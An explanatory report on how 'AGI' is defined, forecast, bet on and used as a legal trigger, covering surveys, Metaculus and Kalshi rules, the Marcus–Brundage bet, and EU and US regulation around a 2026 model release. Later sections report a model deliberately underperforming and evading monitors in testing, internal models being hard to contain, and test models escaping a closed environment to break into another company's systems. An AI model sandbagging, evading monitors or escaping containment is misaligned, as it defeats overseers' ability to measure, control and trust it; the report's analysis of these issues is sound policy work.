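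LEAP's forecasts are newer than the 2023 survey's, but they are also becoming outdated. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic had already reached 3.1 hours.

By its tenth round, the panel was forecasting effects much less directly related to any test of a machine's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* discusses deaths, life expectancy and wealth if AI progress is rapid. Those forecasts depend on medicine and politics as well as on AI.

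### How to check an "AGI date"

A headline could fairly report that experts expect human-level AI around 2047, and another that they expect AGI around 2050. The dates look like agreement, but they belong to different events:

| | HLMI | Full automation of labor | LEAP's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Every task | Every occupation | 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
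| Human standard | Human workers | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional |
| Cost | Below human cost | Below human cost | Up to five times human cost |
| Must be on sale | No | No | Yes |
| Must be in use | No | No | No |
| Date | 2047 | 2116 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| When people answered | October 2023 | October 2023 | April–May 2026 |

Readers should start with the question that people answered, since a summary can misstate it even when its dates are right. The verb phrase usually identifies the event. "Can accomplish" and "could be built" are about capability, "commercially available" is about release, and "assisted" is about use. A question about growth or life expectancy is about impact. Readers should then check which work and humans the question covers, whether the machine has to be cheaper than a person, and when people answered.

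The year in a forecast also needs checking, because it may mark a 10% or a 50% chance, come from an average that matches nobody's view, or apply only if the event happens at all. In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so people could cite either year as the date by which researchers expected it.

Subtracting one published date from another makes sense only if everything except the event stays the same. A survey could find out how long researchers expect adoption to take by asking the same people when machines will be able to do an accountant's work and when machines will be doing most of it.

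## Forecasting questions, prediction markets and bets on AGI

Bets on AGI, unlike surveys, have to be settled, so they need *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding who has won. Forecasting websites write such rules for their questions too. Most of the rules for AGI depend either on what a system can demonstrate or on what a company announces. These two kinds of rules can give different results, because a company might never use the term "AGI" for a system that passes every required test, or might announce AGI when its system is mediocre.

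### Metaculus's two sets of tests

Metaculus is a website that collects people's probabilities for future events and combines them into one forecast. Two of its questions have become standard sources for AGI dates, although neither has "AGI" in its title. One is about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other is about the first general AI system. Each has four tests:

| | "Weakly general" system | General system |
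|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | At least 75% in each of 57 subjects, and 90% on average |
| Problem solving | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
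| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

In an adversarial Turing test, the judges ask difficult questions and try hard to identify the machine. This is much more demanding than the test in which judges usually took GPT-4.5 for a human after conversations of about five minutes.

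One system has to pass all four tests. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the second question, repeats the requirement for "a single unified software system". The system should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or report its progress while it builds the car.

Both questions require a system that somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The announcement only has to describe what the system can do, and doesn't have to call it AGI. A convincing demonstration is enough, and so is a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

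Neither question requires anyone to use the system. A laboratory could have its robot build the model car once, publish the video and scrap the robot. In the accounting example, a comparable question would settle in year 0, two years before the first client, if the company published its results immediately. If the company kept the system secret, the question would stay open until the public learned of it.

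Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of 7 February 2027 in mid-2025, with half of the combined probability between November 2025 and December 2029. The median had been October 2025 when a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, and 14 October 2026 around the end of 2024. The forecast moved more than a year later while AI was improving quickly. One trader on the Manifold market said they bet against weak AGI because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. AI companies have little reason to prove that their newest model can play Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, so the question can stay open even if a system is capable enough to meet the requirements.

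For the more demanding question, the March 2026 estimate from about 1,800 forecasters was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Over the long run, however, forecasts have moved closer. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. Both questions were still open when these forecasts were made, and all the forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra.

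### Contracts on what a company announces

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens. A price of 12 cents suggests that traders think the event is about 12% likely. Several markets have offered contracts on an announcement of AGI.

The crypto-based market Polymarket offered a contract that would pay if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announced by the end of 2026 that it had created AGI. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* recorded 504 traders and $78,000 of trading by June. A contract with the same wording for 2024 had attracted $907,000, according to Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*. The newer contract had so little money in it that one determined trader could have moved its price.

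Kalshi, an American exchange, had two contracts on AGI, which the digital wallet Solflare reproduces. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* covers only OpenAI. *When will any company achieve AGI?* covers every company that at least two major business news sources have reported on, and its rules are much stricter about wording. The company must explicitly state that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Calling a system "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" doesn't count.

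| Contract | Who must announce AGI | Price before Astra's launch | Result on the basis of Brockman's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | OpenAI or an official representative | 12% before 2027 (June 2026) | Probably No, but open to dispute |
| Kalshi, OpenAI only | OpenAI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (April 2026) | No |
| Kalshi, any company | A company, officially and explicitly | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 (June 2026) | No |

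Greg Brockman's remarks in September came closest to satisfying Polymarket's rules, since as OpenAI's president he is clearly an official representative. The better reading is still No, because he gave only a personal view, and sharing an opinion at a company event does not necessarily amount to an announcement by the company. A trader arguing for Yes could also cite the rule that accepts "a consensus of credible reporting", since several headlines attributed the claim to OpenAI.

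Other executives' statements make it even harder to treat Brockman's opinion as OpenAI's position. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) contrasts three answers from OpenAI's leaders. One expected AGI by the end of the year, another put progress towards it at 80%, and Brockman called it a spiritual concept. Polymarket's rules do not specify whose statement counts when OpenAI's representatives disagree. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* had already classified the contract as relying on several sources with "no tie-break". To settle the contract, an approved participant proposes an answer, which stands unless somebody disputes it. Holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on disputes.

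Kalshi's contracts are easier to settle. The OpenAI contract uses only OpenAI as a source, and the company didn't claim AGI in its launch post. The contract covering any company requires an official and explicit statement, which rules out "Welcome to the AGI era". It also rules out Jensen Huang's "AGI has arrived", because Huang didn't say that Nvidia had achieved it. Sam Altman's phrase at the Astra preview, "a very AGI-like thing", matches one of the exclusions almost word for word.

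Kalshi's wording, however strict, doesn't specify what the system must be able to do. A struggling startup that had once appeared in two newspapers could announce AGI to attract attention, and all Yes bets would win. This may partly explain why the price for any company before 2030 was so much higher than the price for OpenAI, though the two prices are also two months apart.

Traders in an earlier Manifold market, *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, gave a 9% chance that OpenAI would make that claim when it released the model. The market's rules accepted statements by "key executives". If a market on Astra had used the same rules, Brockman's job title would have qualified him as a key executive, but traders could still have argued about what he meant.

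### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Both say that eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

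1. Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
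6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-level books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-level, paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

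Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from Marcus's earlier essays but left out those that need a robot, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Their bet allows some tailoring to each task but not ten entirely separate systems. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, which may take months.

The bet requires even less real-world use than the Metaculus questions. The judges are supposed to decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. If nobody has tried a task because it would be unprofitable, the judges may still count it as feasible.

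Brundage will donate $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if he does. At these odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% (10/11) confident of winning for the bet to look fair to him. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would be able to convert proofs.

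The required number explains part of this contrast. Even if AI manages all of the first six tasks, Brundage needs two of the last four, which the two men describe as being at the limits of the most proficient humans. If AI also converts proofs, he still needs a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay or a Nobel-level discovery. He needs one more of the last four for each of the first six that AI fails.

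On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026), who is a party to the bet, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. He posted this just before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his earlier forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, which allowed for more progress than he now saw.

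A task counts as done only when the judges say so, but AI has made clear progress on some of them. On task 10, Astra put the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system must succeed on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics, so one proof is not enough. AI's results in mathematics also help Brundage on task 9, as Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. But mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide whether a famous proof is a "scientific discovery" and whether it changed a paradigm.

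On task 4, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging for Brundage, but the bet covers almost any video game. The evidence on task 7 is weaker. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists many prizes for writing that involved AI, but people did much of the work. In one Japanese prize-winner from 2026, AI apparently only invented the name of a disease. In 2021, a Slovak poetry prize went to a collection by a program trained on 2,108 Slovak works, but people selected and lightly edited the poems, so humans still decided which ones were good.

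### One forecaster's four probabilities

A company can announce AGI without having built it, so an announcement can be more likely than AGI itself. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a forecaster gives these probabilities for events by the end of 2030.

| Event | How to check it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A major AI company declares that it has achieved AGI | Read the announcement | 68% |
| Independent trials show that a system can do most office work as well as skilled adults | Read the results | 45% |
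| Half of all firms have such systems doing most of their office work | Survey the work | 18% |
| The world economy grows by 10% in a year | Read the national accounts | 3% |

The forecaster thinks that if the ability exists, some company will almost certainly declare AGI (90%). If it doesn't exist, a company may well declare AGI anyway (50%), because the term has no agreed test and good publicity is valuable. The chance of a declaration is therefore:

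(0.45 × 0.90) + (0.55 × 0.50) = 0.405 + 0.275 = 0.68

The second term, 27.5%, is the chance of a premature declaration. The chance that a system has the ability but no company declares AGI is 4.5% (0.45 × 0.10). A declaration is more likely than the ability whenever the first of these chances is larger than the second. Here it is more likely by 23 percentage points (27.5 − 4.5).

Different incentives could make a declaration of AGI less likely than the ability itself. If a declaration brought new legal duties, companies might avoid making one. With a 40% chance of a declaration when the ability exists and a 5% chance when it doesn't, the overall chance of a declaration falls to about 21%, less than half the chance of the ability. A trader who correctly predicted AGI could then still lose money on a contract about announcements.

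Deployment can't be more likely than ability, because the deployed systems in the table must be able to do the work. The forecaster gives a 45% chance that systems will have this ability and, if they do, a 40% chance that firms will adopt them widely in time, so the chance of wide deployment is 18% (0.45 × 0.40). Growth of 10% could in principle come from something else, but the forecaster considers that chance negligible. The forecaster gives such growth a 15% chance if wide deployment happens, or about 3% overall (0.18 × 0.15).

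A newspaper could take any of these four numbers and report it as the forecaster's "chance of AGI by 2030".

### Forecasts that can be scored

Few people who forecast AGI have ever learned whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field. Narrower targets are easier to score, as Todd showed in October 2026 by checking his own and other people's forecasts:

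| Target | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
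| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most people about FrontierMath, but his forecast was still much too low: he hadn't expected a score of 97% until 2030. He partly blames a mistake about how benchmark scores grow. They tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so small early gains can signal large later ones. But his median revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may have been too optimistic.

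Scoring also works for probabilities. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1. Todd's forecast scores (1 − 0.07)² ≈ 0.86, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Events with a 7% chance do sometimes happen, so judging a forecaster fairly takes many forecasts.

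Forecasters who underestimated the technology were still right that it would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now, as most forecasters, including Todd, expected. Accuracy on one kind of question therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. Todd's scores are a reason to expect capabilities to arrive sooner than most forecasters do, but not to move forecasts of deployment or economic growth earlier by the same amount.

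Even numerical targets can be scored in more than one way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numbers with events, with 100% meaning progress as fast as in the scenario. They put the pace at about 65% in February and about 75% by July. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories of predictions would have given 75% in February. The scenario's revenue figure was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

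Todd wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. That claim is harder to score than any target in the table because it gives no numerical probability and people would first have to agree on what counts as AGI.

### What precise rules cost

A system can meet an exact rule for AGI even if nobody would call it AGI. The tests in Metaculus's "weakly general" question seemed demanding in 2020, when few programs could do any of them well. A system that passed them today would have shown only that it can chat, work out what pronouns refer to, do school mathematics and play an old video game, which would hardly be enough to replace an accountant.

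The more demanding question may have the same weakness. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that settled the Metaculus question would not be AGI. The market's creator worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might pass. Only seven traders took part, so the estimate matters less than this worry. The worry is reasonable because all four tests are over within hours, and none would show whether a system forgot everything by the next morning.

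The rules can also exclude something that most people would call AGI. A system that ran law firms, hospitals and factories might fail to qualify because its robot hands couldn't fit the smallest parts of a model car. Some people who cite Metaculus's dates have questioned whether forecasters keep such details in mind, or read the title and give a date for AGI as they imagine it. If many do the latter, the September 2032 date combines forecasts of different events.

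Vaguer rules leave more to the judges, who may be biased. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" would have settled as Yes only if industry experts agreed, and one user refused to bet on those terms because they considered "industry experts" biased. Experts who work for AI companies often own shares in them. Marcus and Brundage tried to combine both approaches by choosing concrete tasks and giving judges broad discretion over them, but this works only if both men still trust the judges when one of them is about to lose.

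A rule that looks exact can still be ambiguous. In 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that AI wouldn't be able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Cotra (2026), in *Hurtling through 2026*, had similarly predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new theorems, Cotra decided that this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the question "a bit more ambiguous" when scoring it. Whether a paper is worthy of a journal depends on the mathematics, but getting it into one also depends on editors, referees and the time they take, so Litt could lose his bet before any journal had printed the paper.

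## What triggers duties in law and in company safety policies

A *trigger* is a condition that creates or ends a legal duty. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft used AGI as a trigger until April 2026, but the main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not. Nobody's legal duties changed when Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived. A company's duties under those laws depend on how much computing went into its model, what the model can do, whether it is on the market, how much the company earns and whether something has gone wrong.

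### General-purpose models in the European Union

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category with a far lower standard than AGI despite the similar name. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition, which covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition doesn't compare the model with people, so a chatbot that writes mediocre letters, poems and computer code could meet it.

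"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. *Article 51*, as reproduced by RGPD, puts a model in this group if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may consider how many users the model has, so actual use can matter too. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold the Commission is now reviewing.

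A compute threshold is useful because a company can tell in advance when it will cross it. If each of the roughly 100,000 processors used to train Astra did 10^15 useful operations a second (a round number for illustration), together they would do 10^20 a second. The training run would pass 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes and 10^25 in about 28 hours, long before anyone could test the finished model. The Act therefore requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the higher threshold or learning that it will.

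Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, however. Sarma and colleagues call compute thresholds "crude" because the same amount of compute can produce models of different ability, and companies can design a training run to stay just below the threshold. Outsiders may also struggle to check how much compute a company used, since companies often keep this secret.

### Compute, revenue and incidents in three American states

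California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

SB 53 covers models before and after release. A large developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it makes the model available to others. It must also assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally, which can include models it never sells, and send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

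New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law has the same $500 million revenue threshold and also requires safety frameworks, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold. Unlike the other two laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

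A revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but it measures the company rather than the model. Suppose a startup raises $2 billion, spends most of it on training a very powerful model and has nothing to sell yet. With no revenue, it escapes the heaviest duties in California, even though its model may be as dangerous as OpenAI's. The threshold works like a deployment trigger here, because the company usually has to sell something before its revenue reaches $500 million. The threshold makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, which passed that figure long ago.

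An incident is the easiest trigger to justify because it requires no forecast or theory of intelligence. But it takes effect only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed.

### AGI in an American defence law

Congress has put the term "artificial general intelligence" into law, though only as a subject for the Pentagon to study. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text, part of the annual defence act that became law in December 2025. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials and officers, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

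Section 1535 uses the term four times. The committee must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study technologies that could lead to it, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and plan defences against their use of it. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI.

This omission does little harm. The committee's work includes systems that approach AGI, so its members can plan for a very capable system without agreeing on whether it counts as AGI. The section gives private companies no duties, so none can end up in court over the meaning of the word. The committee has to meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of 2027.

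An earlier Senate bill would have called the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to Congress Docket. The final name refers to "Artificial Intelligence Futures", but DefenseScoop kept the original term in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI count the committee among the most notable of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act.

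The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a September 2025 bill by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could change itself in ways that escape human control. Without the last condition, this would resemble many definitions of AGI. But the duty to submit a model for testing depends on whether training took more than 10^26 operations, not on whether the model meets this definition.

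### What happened when OpenAI released Astra

Three sets of rules were relevant to Astra's release in September 2026: an American review programme, OpenAI's own safety policy and the EU's AI Act.

The American programme began with the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* contrasts this test with the federal government's earlier compute thresholds.

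The order's trigger is therefore a specific capability. The order would not cover an AI system that was excellent at accounting but couldn't break into a computer, though it might cover a program that could only break into computers.

OpenAI agreed to take part within days, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access one customer at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

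Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the nominally voluntary programme amounts to a licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI replaced its planned open launch of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, and it released the model broadly only after the government agreed in July. The think tank infers that OpenAI had learned from what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but the sequence of events can't prove the motive, and the think tank is a strong critic of the administration. The government applied this pressure because of concerns about hacking and national security, and it made no finding that either company had built AGI.

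By the time of Astra's release, OpenAI's own policy had already affected the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking ability. A model reaches this level in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
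- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

Four weeks before launch, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It was not yet sure that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on launch day that it had. The company had also introduced an alignment test that such models must pass before its own staff can use them.

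The Next Web reports that, by Brockman's account, the American government reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. It adds that the EU had no equivalent check before release. The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out the power to evaluate general-purpose models, to check that a provider is obeying the law or to investigate systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the power took effect on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra came out.

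Once the European Commission has opened an evaluation, it can ask for a model's source code and weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can also have every level of access that the company's employees have, and make the company switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators do.

The same regulation slightly weakens The Next Web's point about timing. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market if the provider appears to have broken the law. But a provider can break only rules that already apply to it, and the regulation does not specify how this power would work for a model that has never been on the market. It also creates no routine check before release.

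If Brockman had instead told reporters that AGI was 20 years away, every rule described above would have applied in the same way, because Astra's training compute, its hacking ability and OpenAI's revenue would have been the same. Eight days after the launch, Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed what it wanted from the law, but this was a request to legislators and didn't change any duties either.

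### Powerful models that stay inside the company

A rule that applies only on release doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did, a rule triggered by deployment might never apply to the most capable systems in the world.

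In the accounting example, a law that applied only from the first sale would leave the system unregulated for two years. It would also give the company a reason to delay the sale, because until then the company could use the system to do its own accounts, or to build a better system, without any legal duties.

A model kept inside the company can still cause harm. Someone may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may escape. In July 2026, Fried recalls, the public learned that OpenAI models in testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic told Axios that a model is not safe merely because it is internal.

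European law covers some internal use, but how much is unclear. *Recital 97* of the AI Act excludes models that a company uses before market placement solely for research, development and prototyping, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for "internal processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU.

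Three uses of the same unreleased model show where the difficulty lies:

| Use inside the company | Does the AI Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Researchers see whether it can prove theorems | Probably not, if this is only research |
| It answers support requests from European customers | Probably yes, because it helps to provide a service |
| It writes code for the company's next model | Unclear, because this is development but the next model may become a product |

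A similar question arose when OpenAI's staff used Astra to repair the company's own systems. If those systems served European customers, a lawyer could argue that this work was essential to the service and that Astra was already on the market. OpenAI could reply that it was still testing the model. California's rule avoids this argument because it explicitly mentions internal use.

There are still good reasons to attach some duties to release. Regulators can see a release without access to a company's computers, and researchers can try out ideas without asking for permission if the duties don't apply until then. A model with 100 million users can also cause harms that one with 50 users cannot, such as giving bad medical advice on a large scale. Consumer protection can therefore begin at release, but rules about theft, escape and sabotage have to begin earlier.

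### Who measures the capability

A capability trigger closes this gap only if someone can tell when a model has met it. Usually the company runs the tests, owns the data and knows which results would be inconvenient for it. Anthropic's safety policy is a recent example.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies whether the acceleration is observed or expected. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models.

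METR had published a separate estimate five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data from Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

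These statements are compatible, because METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. But they could lead to different conclusions under a policy that counted only observed acceleration. By Anthropic's account, the company would not yet have met such a threshold. Someone who relied on METR's estimate might conclude that it had, depending on how large a speed-up the policy required.

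Counting expectations gives companies time to take precautions. If a company needs six months to strengthen its security and its threshold is a doubling of research speed, waiting to observe the doubling will make its precautions six months late. Correctly forecasting the doubling six months ahead would let it finish them on time. But forecasts are easy to adjust. A company that didn't want to meet the threshold could lower its forecast, and outsiders would have trouble showing that it was wrong. Anthropic's forecast is more credible because it worked against the company's own freedom of action, although companies also have legal reasons to disclose risks before they sell shares.

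METR's access to internal data helped, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up as well. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the estimate themselves. METR also judged that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration, which is a good argument against relying on the company's measurement alone.

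Under the American executive order, officials keep the hacking test classified and share results with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that developers can therefore do little to challenge the results. The secrecy has a purpose, since if the test were published, companies would know what to train for and attackers might learn what to try.

A model may also distort the measurement by deliberately underperforming. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra did this without being caught by the company's monitors when testers instructed it to underperform and pushed it to evade detection. OpenAI found Astra better aligned than its predecessor overall. Still, a low score on a dangerous task is less reassuring if the model could have got that score on purpose.

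### When security, labour and competition policy need to act

RAND ran exercises in 2024 in which participants had to recommend policies for a world with AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that the recommendations "varied dramatically" with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The exercises can't show which recommendations would have worked, and their summary doesn't separate the effect of the definition from the effect of the time available. But the two are related, because participants who define AGI as a working prototype would still have years to prepare for mass adoption after it arrives, and those who define it as mass adoption would not.

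Sarma and colleagues avoid this problem by matching each policy to a stage based on the policy's aim. The table applies this approach to the accounting example, where the first sale comes in year 2 and half of firms use the system by year 6. It also adds competition policy.

| Aim | Time to act | Suitable evidence | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Before a dangerous ability exists, or as soon as it does | Compute at first, then tests of specific abilities | By year 0 |
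| Competition | When a few companies have access and their rivals don't | Who can use the system, and on what terms | From year 0 |
| Labour | When employers start to change jobs and pay | Surveys of work, hiring and wages | From year 2, with most support by year 6 |

An early security trigger produces false alarms, which are acceptable if the duty is easy to meet, such as reporting a training run to the government. A ban on releasing the model would need stronger evidence.

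Competition problems can also begin before the first sale. The company in the example could open its own accounting firm in year 0 and refuse to sell the system to anyone else. Other accountants would lose clients to a rival whose main advantage they couldn't buy, but a regulator who looked only at sales of accounting software would find nothing wrong. Limited releases create a milder version of this problem. The executive order lets the government help choose which trusted partners get a model early. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly favour some companies, including ones in which the president's family has invested. The Center does not show that they have, but secret criteria would make favouritism hard to detect.

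Some labour policies need no new trigger, because unemployment benefits already respond to what happens to workers, whatever the cause. But if it takes three years to retrain accountants, a programme that starts in year 6 will produce its first graduates in year 9, when the economist has only just noticed the change. Planning for retraining should start around the first sale, even if the government spends most of the money later.

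Sarma and colleagues also suggest triggers for revising plans rather than imposing duties. They say governments should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far away if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both conditions are more specific than "AGI". But only AI companies can easily measure how much of their research AI does, and each has reasons not to disclose this, such as competition and fear of regulation.

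### Whether a law should mention AGI at all

The case for using AGI as a legal trigger is that a list of particular dangers may miss the danger of a system that can combine many skills. A system that is fairly good at hacking, forging documents, renting servers and persuading people to help might stay below the threshold on every separate test, yet be able to combine these skills in a fraud that no specialised program could manage. A test of general ability might catch it. A standard that compares AI with people would also stay useful for longer than a threshold based on the number of operations used in training, which better training methods can make obsolete.

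The best-supported objection to tying duties to AGI is that systems can become seriously dangerous before they reach it. METR notes that the risks it associates with AGI, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, could emerge to a lesser degree from systems that fall short of it. Astra reached OpenAI's highest level of hacking ability while experts were still arguing about whether it was AGI. Under a law that imposed its first security duties when AGI arrived, it would have been unclear whether any applied to Astra, even though the model was already capable of cyberattacks.

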